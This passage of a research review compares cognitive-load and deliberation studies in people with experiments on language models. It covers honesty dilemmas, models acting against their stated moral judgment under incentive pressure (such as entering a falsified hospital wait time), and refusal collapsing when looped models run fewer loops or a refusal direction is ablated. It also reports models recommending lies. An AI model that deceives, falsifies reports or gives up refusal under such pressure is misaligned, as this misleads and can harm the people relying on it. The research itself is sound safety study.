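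The researchers inserted sums between the words, producing strings such as "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the =". In one condition the model had to solve the sums and then answer a yes-or-no question about the sentence. In another it saw the same jumbled text but had to ignore the sums, and in a third it saw the plain sentence. The important measure is how much solving the sums widened the gap between plausible and implausible sentences:

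extra gap = (plausible − implausible accuracy, sums solved) − (plausible − implausible accuracy, sums ignored)

Ordinary distraction should lower accuracy on both plausible and implausible sentences. If the model relies more on plausibility, accuracy should fall further on the implausible ones.

Three of the seven models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, showed this shift in four of the six sentence structures tested, although o3-mini and o4-mini still answered nearly every question correctly. GPT-4o often made mistakes on passives such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", where the main words alone suggest that the bartender blended the cocktail. The other four models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, were generally less accurate on the jumbled text whether or not they had to solve the sums, so the presence of the numbers seems to explain most of the effect for them.

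A model that has really swapped the cocktail and the bartender should both deny that the cocktail did the blending and affirm that the bartender did. The first three models made both errors more often when they solved the sums. The other four showed a wider gap only on questions where the right answer was yes, so they may just have become less likely to affirm something odd.

Emura and Sugawara also tested people, using only sums of two one-digit numbers. They recruited 33 people and kept data from 14 after screening. The gap was 2.5 percentage points for plain sentences, 3.5 with sums to ignore and 6.4 with sums to solve, an increase of 2.9 points between the last two. Guessing would have narrowed the gap, so it can't explain the increase. But the sample was too small for a statistical test, and accuracy on plausible sentences also fell, from 88 per cent with sums to ignore to 82 per cent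 with sums to solve.

This design is better than that of most load experiments on models. The text is the same whether the model solves the sums or ignores them, and the researchers discarded trials with wrong sums, so the remaining answers come from models that did the second task. Emura and Sugawara conclude that solving the sums depleted resources that reading also needs. However, the model had to work out the sums before it answered the question, which put extra text between the sentence and the answer. The three models made the most errors with 30-digit sums, which are harder but also take more tokens to write. The instructions also differed, telling the model to attend to the numbers in one version and to ignore them in the other. A control in which the model copies out sums that are already solved would help separate these explanations.

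### Counting with a second task

A reasoning model can keep notes on most tasks, which makes it hard to fill whatever internal capacity it has. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan chose a task where notes help little. They asked 205 models to count identical items in a string, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas. Because the items look the same, a model that writes "40" partway through can't tie that number to a place in the string. Dai and Fan defined counting capacity as the length up to which a model gives the exact number more often than not. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627.

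Reasoning made little difference to counting. Across 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. But when the task was to track objects as they swapped places, reasoning raised capacity in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6. Claude Sonnet 5 could count only 89 items but could follow a chain of about 300 pointers, in which one word leads to the next. A chain of thought therefore works as external memory only when the model can write down its place and find it again, which it mostly can't do when counting.

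To test for a shared capacity, Dai and Fan placed a second task before the string and asked for both answers. In one condition the second task was a pointer chain. In two others, the model had to apply a rule to a row or a grid of digits and report how many cells then held a given digit. These two tasks were set at 60 per cent of the size the model could manage when given the task alone. Two easy controls used a grid of similar length with the answer printed in the prompt, and a passage with a question about one fact in it. Dai and Fan first ran one scan per condition, testing increasingly long strings until the model could no longer count them correctly, and then repeated the main conditions five times. The table gives counting capacity as a fraction of its value with no second task.

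| Second task | Claude Sonnet 5, one scan | Claude Sonnet 5, five scans | Gemini 3.7 Flash, one scan | Gemini 3.7 Flash, five scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with answer printed (control) | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Passage with a question (control) | not run | 0.90 | not run | 1.03 |
| Pointer chain | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| Rule on a row | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.08 |
| Rule on a grid | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

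The rule on a row showed no effect over five scans. In a single scan it had lowered the count by more than a quarter in both models, which looked like the best evidence for a shared capacity. But Gemini's capacity varied from 290 to 394 items even with no second task, so one low count was weak evidence. The small early load experiments on people had the same weakness.

Five scans can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations, by the statistical power formula used for the human studies. For Gemini, this is roughly 74 items, or a fifth of its capacity, and the grid rule's effect was about that size. Gemini's capacity under the grid rule differed from its capacity when counting alone (p = 0.03), but this was one of ten comparisons with counting alone, and it did not differ from the control grid of similar length (p = 0.24). In single scans, Gemini's capacity also fell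 from 0.91 to 0.76 of normal as the grid grew from 26 to 102 regions. This decline would be expected if the two tasks shared a capacity, but nobody has repeated most of those scans.

The evidence that the pointer chain lowers Claude's counting capacity is much stronger. All five scans gave a capacity between 62 and 64 items, compared with 91 to 100 for counting alone, and Claude followed the chain correctly every time. This result is odd because, if the tasks share a capacity, the rule tasks should have competed with counting more, since they require the model to combine information from a whole row or grid. Dai and Fan had originally included the pointer chain as a control, because a model can write down each link as it goes.

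Claude also lost count at 63 items in one of the five scans with the passage, and at 64 in a repeat of the counting test with no second task. The chain may therefore trigger a failure that the model is already prone to at that length. Varying the length of the chain would help to settle this. If the two tasks share a capacity, a longer chain should make the model lose count even earlier, but if the model is simply prone to failing near 63 items, it should still lose count there.

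Measuring only counting capacity can also miss a cost to the other task. Claude's failures on the grids persisted over five scans, unlike the effect of the rule on a row. Claude got only 65 per cent of the grids right, even though they were well within the size it could manage without a second task. To measure the cost, researchers would need Claude's accuracy on the same grids without the counting.

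Three open models solved the rule tasks at most 7 per cent of the time, so they were not really under the intended load. Scoring only the counting task would have missed this. In one of these models, Qwen3.6 35B, the easy controls alone cut counting capacity nearly in half, about as much as the harder tasks did.

Dai and Fan write that their evidence is consistent with a shared resource but does not distinguish it from other kinds of interference between tasks.

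None of these studies measured refusal. Emura and Sugawara cite the cognitive overload papers of 2024 as evidence that safety mechanisms degrade under load, but their own experiment contained no harmful requests. A second task that disrupts counting might not affect refusal. To count, a model has to keep a running total that appears nowhere in the text, whereas the words that make a request harmful usually stay in the prompt. Researchers could test this by keeping Dai and Fan's second tasks and controls and replacing the string of letters with harmful requests and similarly worded harmless ones.

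## Thinking before a moral choice in people and in models, 2026

Cognitive load experiments limit how much people can think before a moral choice. Researchers can also encourage more thinking, by making a person wait or having a model write out its reasoning, and see whether the choice changes. Two studies did this with language models in 2026 and found that this made the models more honest and less likely to break a rule. The first, from Google DeepMind, contrasts its result with evidence that people become less honest when they have time to think, but that evidence is more mixed than the contrast suggests.

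### Whether honesty comes first in people

Lying may take effort, because a liar has to hold back the truth and make up something else. If so, cognitive load and time pressure should make people more honest. But honesty may also take effort, because it means resisting temptation, and in that case load and time pressure should make people lie more.

Capraro (2016), in *Does the truth come naturally?*, tested whether hurry affects honesty in 1,013 Americans recruited online. Each learned that they belonged to Group 1 or Group 2 and had to report the number. A true report earned them and a stranger 10 cents each, while a false one earned them 20 cents and the stranger 9. The group number appeared only on the final screen, so nobody could work out the profitable answer in advance. Capraro asked half of the participants to answer within five seconds and the other half to think for at least 30.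 In the hurried group, 56.7 per cent told the truth, compared with 44.2 per cent in the other group. The hurried group's rate was significantly higher than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so guessing alone can't explain it.

However, the screen always showed the true number, so hurried people might simply have copied it. To test this, Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018), in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game*, showed about half of 1,389 new participants the other person's number, so that copying it would be a lie. Among people who saw their own number, 65.5 per cent were honest under time pressure and 56.8 per cent after a delay (p = 0.017). Among those who saw the other person's number, the figures were 72.5 and 69.7 per cent (p = 0.415).

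Copying alone would have made the second group less honest when hurried, but it could still be part of the explanation. If hurry added 6 points of honesty and also made another 3 per cent of people copy the number, honesty would rise by 9 points in the first group and by 3 in the second, which is almost exactly what happened. The difference between the two groups' effects was not significant (p = 0.24), so whether copying played a part remains unclear. Neither study had a group without a time rule, so the enforced wait may have made people less honest, rather than the hurry making them more so.

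Whether relying on intuition makes people lie more seems to depend on who loses from the lie. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis and colleagues, 2019) combined 73 experiments, with 12,711 participants, in which researchers used time pressure, cognitive load, fatigue or other means to make people rely on intuition. When a lie harmed only something abstract, such as the research budget, these manipulations raised the odds of lying by 46 per cent. If half of people normally lie, that would bring the share to about 59 per cent. When a particular person stood to lose, the manipulations had no significant effect. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people have intuitive urges both to lie for profit and to be kind, and that these cancel out when the victim is a specific person.

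This is weaker evidence about load than the number of experiments suggests. Only seven used a secondary task and 14 used time pressure, while 30 used depletion, which has hardly any effect in large replications. The difference between abstract and specific victims also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). It was clearer among the seven most precise experiments, but the four with a specific victim were all Capraro's and used the same game, so the game could explain the difference.

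The experiments on load itself have conflicting results. In *Limited capacity to lie*, Van 't Veer, Stel and van Beest (2014) had 173 people roll a die in private and report the results, one of which determined their pay. People were more honest under high load, and Van 't Veer and colleagues concluded that limited capacity reveals a tendency to be honest. But Köbis and colleagues estimate from the same data that one of 87 people lied under high load and ten of 86 under low load, so the result depends on about nine people. They also include a load experiment by Welsh and Ordóñez, in which load made the odds of lying about five times as high. In two of three later die-roll experiments, a heavier load reduced lying. In the third, it reduced lying for a gain but increased lying to avoid a loss.

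Replication has weakened the case that time pressure makes people cheat more. In 2012 Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer reported this effect in two experiments with 72 people each. *Does Honesty Require Time?* (2020) repeated one of them with 428 people and found no increase in cheating under time pressure. The data were about 16 times as likely if time pressure had no effect as if it had one.

Hurried people may also be honest because they have not noticed that they could lie. Konrad, Lohse and Simon (2017) separated noticing the chance to lie from deciding whether to take it, and found that more time did not affect the conscious decision to misreport. Capraro's participants had answered questions about which choice paid best, so they knew that lying was profitable, though they still had to work out which number to type. As with sacrificial dilemmas, neither load nor hurry has a reliable overall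 effect on honesty, and the direction of any effect seems to vary with the task.

### More reasoning and more honest advice

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave language models everyday dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises you for an analysis that a teammate produced. You can accept the praise, or correct the manager and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to recommend one of two options, labelled A and B. The researchers took its immediate answer from the probabilities it assigned to the two letters directly after the dilemma. To get a reasoned answer, they first told it to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length.

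Six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families favoured the honest option about 80 per cent of the time when they answered without reasoning first, and less often as honesty required a greater sacrifice. Reasoning made honesty more likely in all three families, and longer reasoning generally increased it further. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest when it reasoned, but the improvement was almost the same at its low, medium and high reasoning levels.

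Yuan and colleagues present this as the opposite of what Capraro found in people, but the two situations differ in more than who is thinking. Capraro's participants lied for their own profit, while the models advised somebody else and had nothing to gain. The models' immediate answers were also mostly honest already, so reasoning strengthened their usual response, whereas in Greene's theory effortful thought overrides an automatic reaction.

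Some of the effect may not come from reasoning. In many of the cases where a model's answer changed, the instruction to deliberate was enough to make the answer honest before the model had written any reasoning. The wording may hint that the question is a moral one. Such a hint could also change a person's answer, and that change would not be due to the person's thinking.

The researchers also tested whether the models were reasoning their way to honesty. They took reasoning by Gemma 3 27B, half of it leading to honest advice and half to dishonest advice, and cut each text off before it revealed the decision. Gemini 3 Flash then predicted the decision from what remained, on average about 1,000 words. It was correct for 97 per cent of the texts that led to honesty but only 53 per cent of those that led to dishonesty, which is close to chance. Many of the texts were balanced lists of pros and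 cons. In one example, a babysitter has given a chicken sandwich to the child of strict vegetarians. Gemma weighed trust, the child's hunger and the babysitter's income at length without favouring either side, and then recommended a lie.

The texts do contain some information about dishonest decisions. Gemini predicted dishonesty for 53 per cent of the texts that led to it and about 3 per cent of the others, which in signal detection terms is a d′ close to 2. Its predictions of dishonesty in this balanced sample were therefore right about 95 per cent of the time (53 out of 56). Still, about half of the dishonest decisions seem to have come without visible warning. When the researchers cut the texts at 1,000 words instead, Gemini identified 70 per cent of the dishonest cases for Gemma, 73 per cent for Olmo and 81 per cent for the larger Qwen model, although some of those texts had already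 revealed the decision.

Since the arguments did not seem to explain the whole effect, Yuan and colleagues tested whether honest and dishonest answers differ in stability. They reworded the dilemmas, had the models reason again from scratch, and added slight random noise to the models' activations. All three changes reversed dishonest answers more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues propose that honest answers occupy a large, connected region of a model's activations, while dishonest ones occupy small, scattered regions. In their account, reasoning shifts the activations, which are more likely to leave a dishonest region than an honest one.

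To test this idea, the researchers took pairs of reasoning texts that had led to the same answer and moved in small steps from the activations at the end of one text to those at the end of the other. Gemma 3 12B gave the same answer throughout all 192 paths between honest endpoints, but failed to give it at some point on 31 of 192 paths between dishonest ones. The difference was larger in Olmo 3 7B. The smallest Gemma and Qwen models, however, gave the same answer throughout every path of both kinds until the researchers added noise.

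The difference in how often answers reverse is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rarer answer will usually seem less stable. Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas, 80 honestly and 20 dishonestly. If it reasons again and ten answers change in each direction, half of the dishonest answers have reversed but only an eighth of the honest ones, and the total is still 80 honest answers. Stability can explain why reasoning raises honesty only if more answers change from dishonest to honest than from honest to dishonest.

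The study also had no matched-length control. If moving around were enough, writing a long, neutral description of the dilemma might also make a model more honest.

### Reasoning about the stakes or restating the facts

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests whether models act on their own moral judgment. One of its 248 scenarios concerns Dana, who works in a hospital's administration. The average emergency-room wait was 38 minutes, but a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, depends on reporting less than 30. Dana can enter 38, enter 29 or ask for an extension. The model answered once as an observer, saying what Dana should do, and once in a separate conversation as Dana. OLMo-3 7B consistently said as an observer that Dana should enter 38, but as Dana it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

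To see how much of this came from the pressure, Reblitz-Richardson wrote a second version of each scenario without the incentive. The main comparison used 136 scenarios in which OLMo-3's actions had varied or gone against its judgment. The model mostly took the action it had judged wrong in 19 per cent of these scenarios, compared with 10 per cent of the versions without the incentive, a difference of borderline significance. Measured more sensitively, by the probability the model assigned to each option, pressure widened the gap between its actions and judgments by 5.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.1 to 8.6).

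Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also acted against its judgment more often under pressure. Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same base model, showed no detectable effect of this kind. As with refusal, the training that follows the base model seems to matter a great deal.

Reblitz-Richardson then had OLMo-3 and Llama write up to 512 tokens before acting. In one condition the models reasoned about what was at stake, and in the other they restated the situation in detail without evaluating it. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of the violating option (the one that breaks the moral norm).

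| Comparison | OLMo-3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning instead of restating | −7.7 | −35.0 |
| Restatement cut short instead of complete | +3.4 | −3.0 (not significant) |
| Reasoning instead of a restatement cut short | −11.2 | −32.0 |
| Only 64 tokens of reasoning instead of restating | +2.4 (not significant) | −20.5 |
| Reasoning instead of restating, no pressure | −5.2 | −20.8 |

The second row is included because OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the limit only 8 per cent of the time, so the researcher had to interrupt it and ask for an answer. Llama finished 90 per cent of the time. Interrupting a restatement made OLMo-3 slightly more likely to choose the violating option and had no detectable effect on Llama. The interruption therefore can't explain the benefit of reasoning in OLMo-3, and may even have made that benefit look smaller than it was. Llama's larger figure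 doesn't show that reasoning helps it more, because the two models faced different scenarios and OLMo-3 rarely got to finish.

Reasoning seems to have reduced violations by about the same proportion with or without pressure, rather than working specifically against temptation, though a modest extra effect under pressure is possible. In OLMo-3, the probability of the violating option after reasoning was 72 per cent of its level after a restatement when there was pressure, and 73 per cent when there was none. In Llama, the figures were 30 and 32 per cent.

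These results show that the content of what a model writes before it acts matters, apart from its length. When OLMo-3's restatement began with a sentence naming the moral norm at stake, the probability of the violating option fell by 2.5 points, about a third of the effect of reasoning (plausible range 18 to 64 per cent). The results also count against the idea that moving the model's activations is enough to produce the effect of reasoning, since restating the situation moves them too. Restating may still be better than answering at once, but this comparison doesn't test that.

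The result also fits the idea that a long puzzle weakens refusal simply because the model writes about the puzzle instead of the request. But restating a story is easy, so the experiment did not put the models under heavy cognitive load. A third condition could fill the same 512 tokens with a difficult puzzle. If the models then chose the violating option more often than after a restatement, difficulty would matter. If they chose it equally often, the lack of moral reasoning would be enough to explain both results.

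### When following the rule harms someone

In nearly all of these scenarios, the option that followed the norm also did less harm. Reasoning might therefore have made the models more careful about people or only more obedient to rules. To test which, Reblitz-Richardson used 264 new scenarios in which a written rule requires approval before an action, but waiting for it lets someone else suffer a loss. The model could follow the rule, break it openly to prevent the loss without gaining anything itself, or contact the approver, which follows the rule but comes too late to help.

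Reasoning made both models less likely to break the rule to protect the third party. Compared with restating the situation, it lowered that probability by 7.6 points in OLMo-3 and 5.0 in Llama. OLMo-3 became more likely to follow the rule, by 12.3 points. Llama instead became more likely to contact the approver, and its overall shift was only about a seventh as large as in the original scenarios. The loss may have had some influence on Llama's choices, but the two sets of scenarios also differ in other ways, so their effects are not strictly comparable.

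OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed a larger change. It broke the rule to prevent the loss in 54 per cent of 258 scenarios when it had to answer without reasoning, and in 25 per cent when it reasoned normally. It switched directly between following the rule and breaking it in 44 cases, 42 of them towards following it. Its training to reason about written policies may have encouraged the shift towards the rule. However, there was no restatement condition for this model, so the amount of text could have contributed to the change.

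Whether these shifts are for the worse depends on one's view of rules. Reblitz-Richardson checked ten of the scenarios by hand and chose to break the rule in nine. If reasoning mainly makes a model more likely to follow the rule in a scenario, then a load that displaces this reasoning would do harm where the rule protects people and might help where it does not. The direction of a load effect would then depend on the rule, much as it seems to depend on the task in the human experiments.

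None of this establishes how load affects refusal. The models picked from a fixed menu, and the violating option usually served the goal the scenario gave them. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request has no such menu and turns down someone else's goal. Refusal may also depend on different information than the models' choices in these scenarios. In earlier work, Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in OLMo-3 relies on a narrow signal of harm. That signal might have kept the model closer to its own judgment when the violating option would hurt an absent person. There was no sign of this, but the comparison could have detected only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more.

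## What happens to refusal when computation is cut, 2026

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, allow a cleaner test of reduced computation than a side task does, because an experimenter can cut their computation per token without changing the prompt or the weights. In October 2026 researchers reported that small recurrent-depth models helped with harmful requests more often when they had less computation, although harmful and harmless requests could still be told apart from the models' activations. Further training restored much of the lost refusal while computation stayed reduced.

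### Models that repeat their layers

An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once. A recurrent-depth model passes it through the same block of layers several times, and each pass is called a loop:

hₖ₊₁ = f(hₖ, x)

Here x is the input, hₖ is the list of activations after k loops, and f is the block, whose weights are the same in every loop. After the last loop, an output layer turns the activations into a prediction of the next token. Whoever runs the model can choose the number of loops, and fewer loops take less computation and time.

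In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a family of looped models called Ouro. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters and a block of 24 layers. It normally runs the block four times, so each token goes through 96 layers of computation, and running two loops halves that. On the MMLU knowledge test, its base version scored 41.2 per cent with one loop, 60.4 with two and 67.5 with four. Its score fell beyond the four loops used in training, to 64.5 per cent with eight.

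Zhu and colleagues also gave the models 330 harmful requests, and the responses became less harmful as the number of loops rose from one to eight. This improvement continued past four loops, where accuracy on other tasks was falling, so a general gain in capacity can't easily explain it.

### Fewer loops and fewer refusals

In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) compared the loss of refusal with the loss of other abilities. They used 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, including 100 of each kind matched by topic, and 120 grade-school maths problems. Another model judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it gave harmful help.

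Models often write badly when run with few loops, and a judge may count repetitive, on-topic nonsense as harmful help. The researchers therefore discarded any response in which more than a quarter of the three-word sequences had appeared earlier in it, or more than 2 per cent of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. The table shows the results for the remaining responses. "Thinking" marks the versions with extra training in reasoning.

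| Model | Loops | Maths solved | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Refusal gap (points) | Harmful requests helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 43.3% | 66.4% | 40.0% | 26.4 | 27.0% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 2 | 70.0% | 71.6% | 15.1% | 56.5 | 23.6% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 78.3% | 88.7% | 15.0% | 73.7 | 7.9% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 30.8% | 30.6% | 17.3% | 13.3 | 62.2% |
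| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 2 | 69.2% | 70.5% | 6.2% | 64.4 | 20.5% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 77.5% | 87.3% | 4.6% | 82.7 | 3.8% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 51.7% | 59.6% | 13.3% | 46.3 | 34.4% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2 | 78.3% | 86.2% | 6.1% | 80.1 | 5.4% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 80.0% | 88.5% | 5.0% | 83.4 | 3.5% |

When Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ran two loops instead of four, the number of maths problems it solved fell from 93 to 83 out of 120, so it kept 89 per cent of its accuracy. But the number of harmful requests it helped with rose from 10 to 53. A larger judging model classified fewer responses as harmful, but the increase was similar, from 2.7 to 16.3 per cent.

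That comparison exaggerates the contrast, because even a small rise can multiply a rate that starts near zero. Measured the same way as accuracy, the refusal gap at two loops was 78 per cent of its full value. The larger Thinking model hardly changed at two loops and kept 98 per cent of its accuracy and 96 per cent of its gap. Its refusals fell substantially only with a single loop.

At one loop, all three models kept a smaller share of their refusal gap than of their maths accuracy, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference excludes zero only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. The difference was 24 points in that model (5 to 43), 19 points in Ouro-1.4B (−2 to 41) and 9 points in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (−7 to 25). The Ouro-1.4B-Thinking result also comes from the messiest data, because the filter left only 98 harmful and 75 harmless responses from that model at one loop.

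With fewer loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking became more biased against refusing and worse at refusing selectively. In signal detection terms, its refusal rates imply that sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.8 at four loops to 2.1 at two and 0.4 at one, while bias against refusing (c) rose from 0.3 to 0.5 and then 0.7.

Because running fewer loops also changes how much a model writes, Azizi and colleagues repeated the measurement with capped reasoning and a forced answer, and again with the answers to each prompt trimmed to the same length at every depth. Before filtering, the refusal gaps from these methods and from ordinary generation differed by at most 3.5 points at two or more loops, and by at most 15.6 points at one loop.

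They also compared the probability of a fixed complying sentence with that of a fixed refusal, without having the models write anything. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking favoured complying for 40.5 per cent of harmful prompts at four loops and 77.0 per cent at one, while the share for harmless prompts barely changed (76.0 and 78.0 per cent). Ouro-1.4B also shifted towards complying with harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no such effect, so the evidence for that model comes only from the text it wrote.

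### Recognising harm without refusing

Azizi and colleagues measured harm recognition by training a simple classifier on the activations after each loop. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, its AUROC was 0.986 after four loops and 0.967 after one, a far smaller drop than the collapse in refusal. The classifier may have relied partly on alarming words, because the prompts were not matched word for word.

Zhu and colleagues had explained the safety gain from extra loops differently. When they plotted the directions in which activations varied most, harmful and harmless prompts moved farther apart with each loop, and most unsafe responses came from prompts near the boundary between the two groups. Both explanations may be right, since a trained classifier can detect a difference too small to stand out in such a plot.

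Azizi and colleagues argue that refusal survives a cut in computation better in models whose refusal direction settles earlier. They computed this direction after each loop and compared it with the one at full depth. After one loop, the cosine similarity was 0.41 in Ouro-1.4B, 0.49 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.84 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. The largest model fits their argument, but the two smaller ones do not, because Ouro-1.4B had a lower similarity than Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and kept more of its refusal gap. The link is tentative because it rests on only three models.

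Interventions give stronger evidence that the direction matters, at least in one model. Removing it from Ouro-1.4B at full depth cut refusals of harmful prompts from 95 to 13 per cent and the refusal gap from 80 points to 8. Removing it from the Thinking models cut refusals less, from 98 to 75 per cent in the smaller model and from 95 to 89 per cent in the larger, so something else must also support refusal there.

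Adding the direction at one loop moved the gap in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking from −17 to +22 points. A random direction of the same length moved it to −5, so up to a third of the improvement may come simply from disturbing the activations. In the other two models, adding the direction restored refusal but not the ability to refuse selectively, since refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose by similar amounts.

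Earlier work on ordinary models had found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found both directions in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two were closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly unrelated in the late ones. When the model wrote harmful text, its activations often moved along the harmfulness direction as it wrote, even if they had not while it read the request.

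Chua and colleagues took their harmful and harmless examples from collections with different topics, so the harmfulness direction may partly reflect topic. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. In three model families, the harm signal stayed strong at the request, but the refusal signal weakened where the answer began.

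Chua and colleagues then trained two models so that harmful inputs activated both directions together and harmless inputs activated neither. Harmful responses to adversarial requests fell by more than three quarters, and the models also refused fewer harmless requests. The training also taught refusals directly, so the link between the two directions may not explain all of the improvement.

### Asking for a safety check

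If a model can recognise harm without acting on it, telling it to look for harm might be enough to make it refuse. Chu, Qu and colleagues tested this in March 2026 in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They had six models translate 94 hateful passages, either with no mention of safety or with an instruction to check the text for safety first. With the check, five models produced harmful translations less than 5 per cent of the time. The sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, went from translating every passage to translating 27.7 per cent. In all six models, what the model did matched its safety verdict more than 93 per cent of the time.

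Chu and colleagues conclude that the models could already distinguish harmful from harmless content but didn't always use that ability. A shortage of capacity doesn't easily explain the result, since checking the passage for harm was an extra task and should have left less capacity for refusal. However, writing out a verdict also gave the models more tokens to compute with. A control task of matched length, such as describing the passage's grammar before translating it, would show whether the result came from the check itself or from the extra tokens.

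The check may also have made the models refuse harmless requests more often, but this test included no harmless passages to measure that. All six models were old by 2026, and translating hate speech can be legitimate, for instance for a content moderator. Still, the result fits the evidence from reasoning models that what a model writes about a request matters more than how much it writes.

### Training at more than one depth

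Azizi and colleagues next asked whether a model with few loops could learn to refuse. They trained copies of Ouro-1.4B on the same extra safety data: harmful prompts with refusals, ordinary instructions and worked maths problems. For one copy, they trained only the output after the final loop. For another, they picked a loop at random for each example and trained the output at that point.

| Training | Loops | Harmful requests helped | Harmless requests refused | Refusal gap (points) | Maths solved |
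|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 1 | 27.0% | 40.0% | 26.4 | 43.3% |
| None added | 2 | 23.6% | 15.1% | 56.5 | 70.0% |
| None added | 4 | 7.9% | 15.0% | 73.7 | 78.3% |
| Final loop | 1 | 0.9% | 86.5% | 11.8 | 31.7% |
| Final loop | 2 | 1.2% | 44.9% | 53.9 | 61.7% |
| Final loop | 4 | 0.4% | 23.6% | 74.1 | 80.0% |
| Random loop | 1 | 0.8% | 58.5% | 39.9 | 30.0% |
| Random loop | 2 | 1.2% | 27.5% | 70.1 | 66.7% |
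| Random loop | 4 | 1.5% | 17.6% | 79.7 | 78.3% |

Both kinds of training nearly eliminated help with harmful requests at every depth. At one loop, final-loop training did so by making the model refuse almost everything, while random-loop training left it much more selective. This advantage held in repeated training. Over three runs, the one-loop gap averaged 43 points with random-loop training and 7 with final-loop training.

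The model with random-loop training had a refusal gap of 70 points at two loops, nearly as large as the released model's 74 points at four, so refusing selectively did not require the other two loops. One loop seems to be too few, because even with this training the gap was only half its size at full depth, and the model refused most harmless requests.

The researchers repeated the comparison on Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs only its middle section repeatedly, normally about 32 times. The released version refused harmful requests so unreliably that cutting computation could reduce refusal only slightly, so they first trained it to refuse them.

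| Loops | Harmful requests helped, final-loop training | Refusal gap, final-loop training | Harmful requests helped, random-loop training | Refusal gap, random-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | −19 points | 0.8% | 0 points |
| 4 | 19.4% | 45 points | 4.0% | 38 points |
| 8 | 4.0% | 52 points | 2.7% | 46 points |
| 32 | 3.1% | 57 points | 1.9% | 53 points |

After final-loop training, cutting three quarters of Huginn's loops had little effect on how often it gave harmful help, but at four loops the rate was six times as high as at full depth. After random-loop training, the rate stayed at or below 4.0 per cent at every depth tested. The two versions differed only in the depth at which they were trained, so the loops that were cut cannot have been necessary for withholding harmful help.

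This repair looks less successful when measured by the refusal gap, which was slightly smaller with random-loop training than with final-loop training from four loops upward. At one loop, the gap with random-loop training was zero, so the model refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones. The one-loop results for final-loop training mean little, because the filter discarded 88 per cent of the responses to harmful prompts. Training can therefore make a model safe with very little computation, but it did not enable Huginn to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in a single loop.

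### A shortage or a gap in training

Azizi and colleagues removed layers from ordinary models and found that refusal held up better than maths. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89 per cent of its refusal gap but 63 per cent of its maths accuracy. The filter kept only 35 per cent of that model's responses to harmful prompts, but Qwen2.5-1.5B showed a similar difference with one layer removed and 72 per cent of its responses kept. If refusal simply needed more computation than other abilities, it should have declined first, so such a need doesn't explain why refusal is fragile in the looped models.

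Looped models also do not appear to use more computation where a person might think harder. Ouro has a built-in rule for stopping early, and it stopped at most 0.06 of a loop later on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight models and found that the most likely next token switched between loops about as often on harder maths problems as on easier ones. In six of the eight, the first loop settled 76 to 89 per cent of the tokens in an answer. The remaining tokens can still matter a great deal, since one word at the start of a reply may decide whether it is a refusal.

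The alternative explanation is mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training did not cover runs with fewer loops. This fits Huginn well, because training with fewer loops prevented most of the harmful help. It fits the released Ouro-1.4B less well. Ouro-1.4B is a base model, so it presumably learned to refuse during pretraining, when Zhu and colleagues trained the predictions after every loop together. Its early loops may therefore have learned refusal poorly despite some training. If so, random-loop training shows that they could learn it better, but not that they were previously untrained.

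The repair could also fit a capacity account if practice makes refusal less demanding, as it does many human skills. The released models might then have needed the later loops even though the retrained ones did not. If so, a hard side task should harm refusal most before retraining and when the model runs few loops. Researchers could test this by varying the number of loops and the difficulty of a side task in the same experiment.

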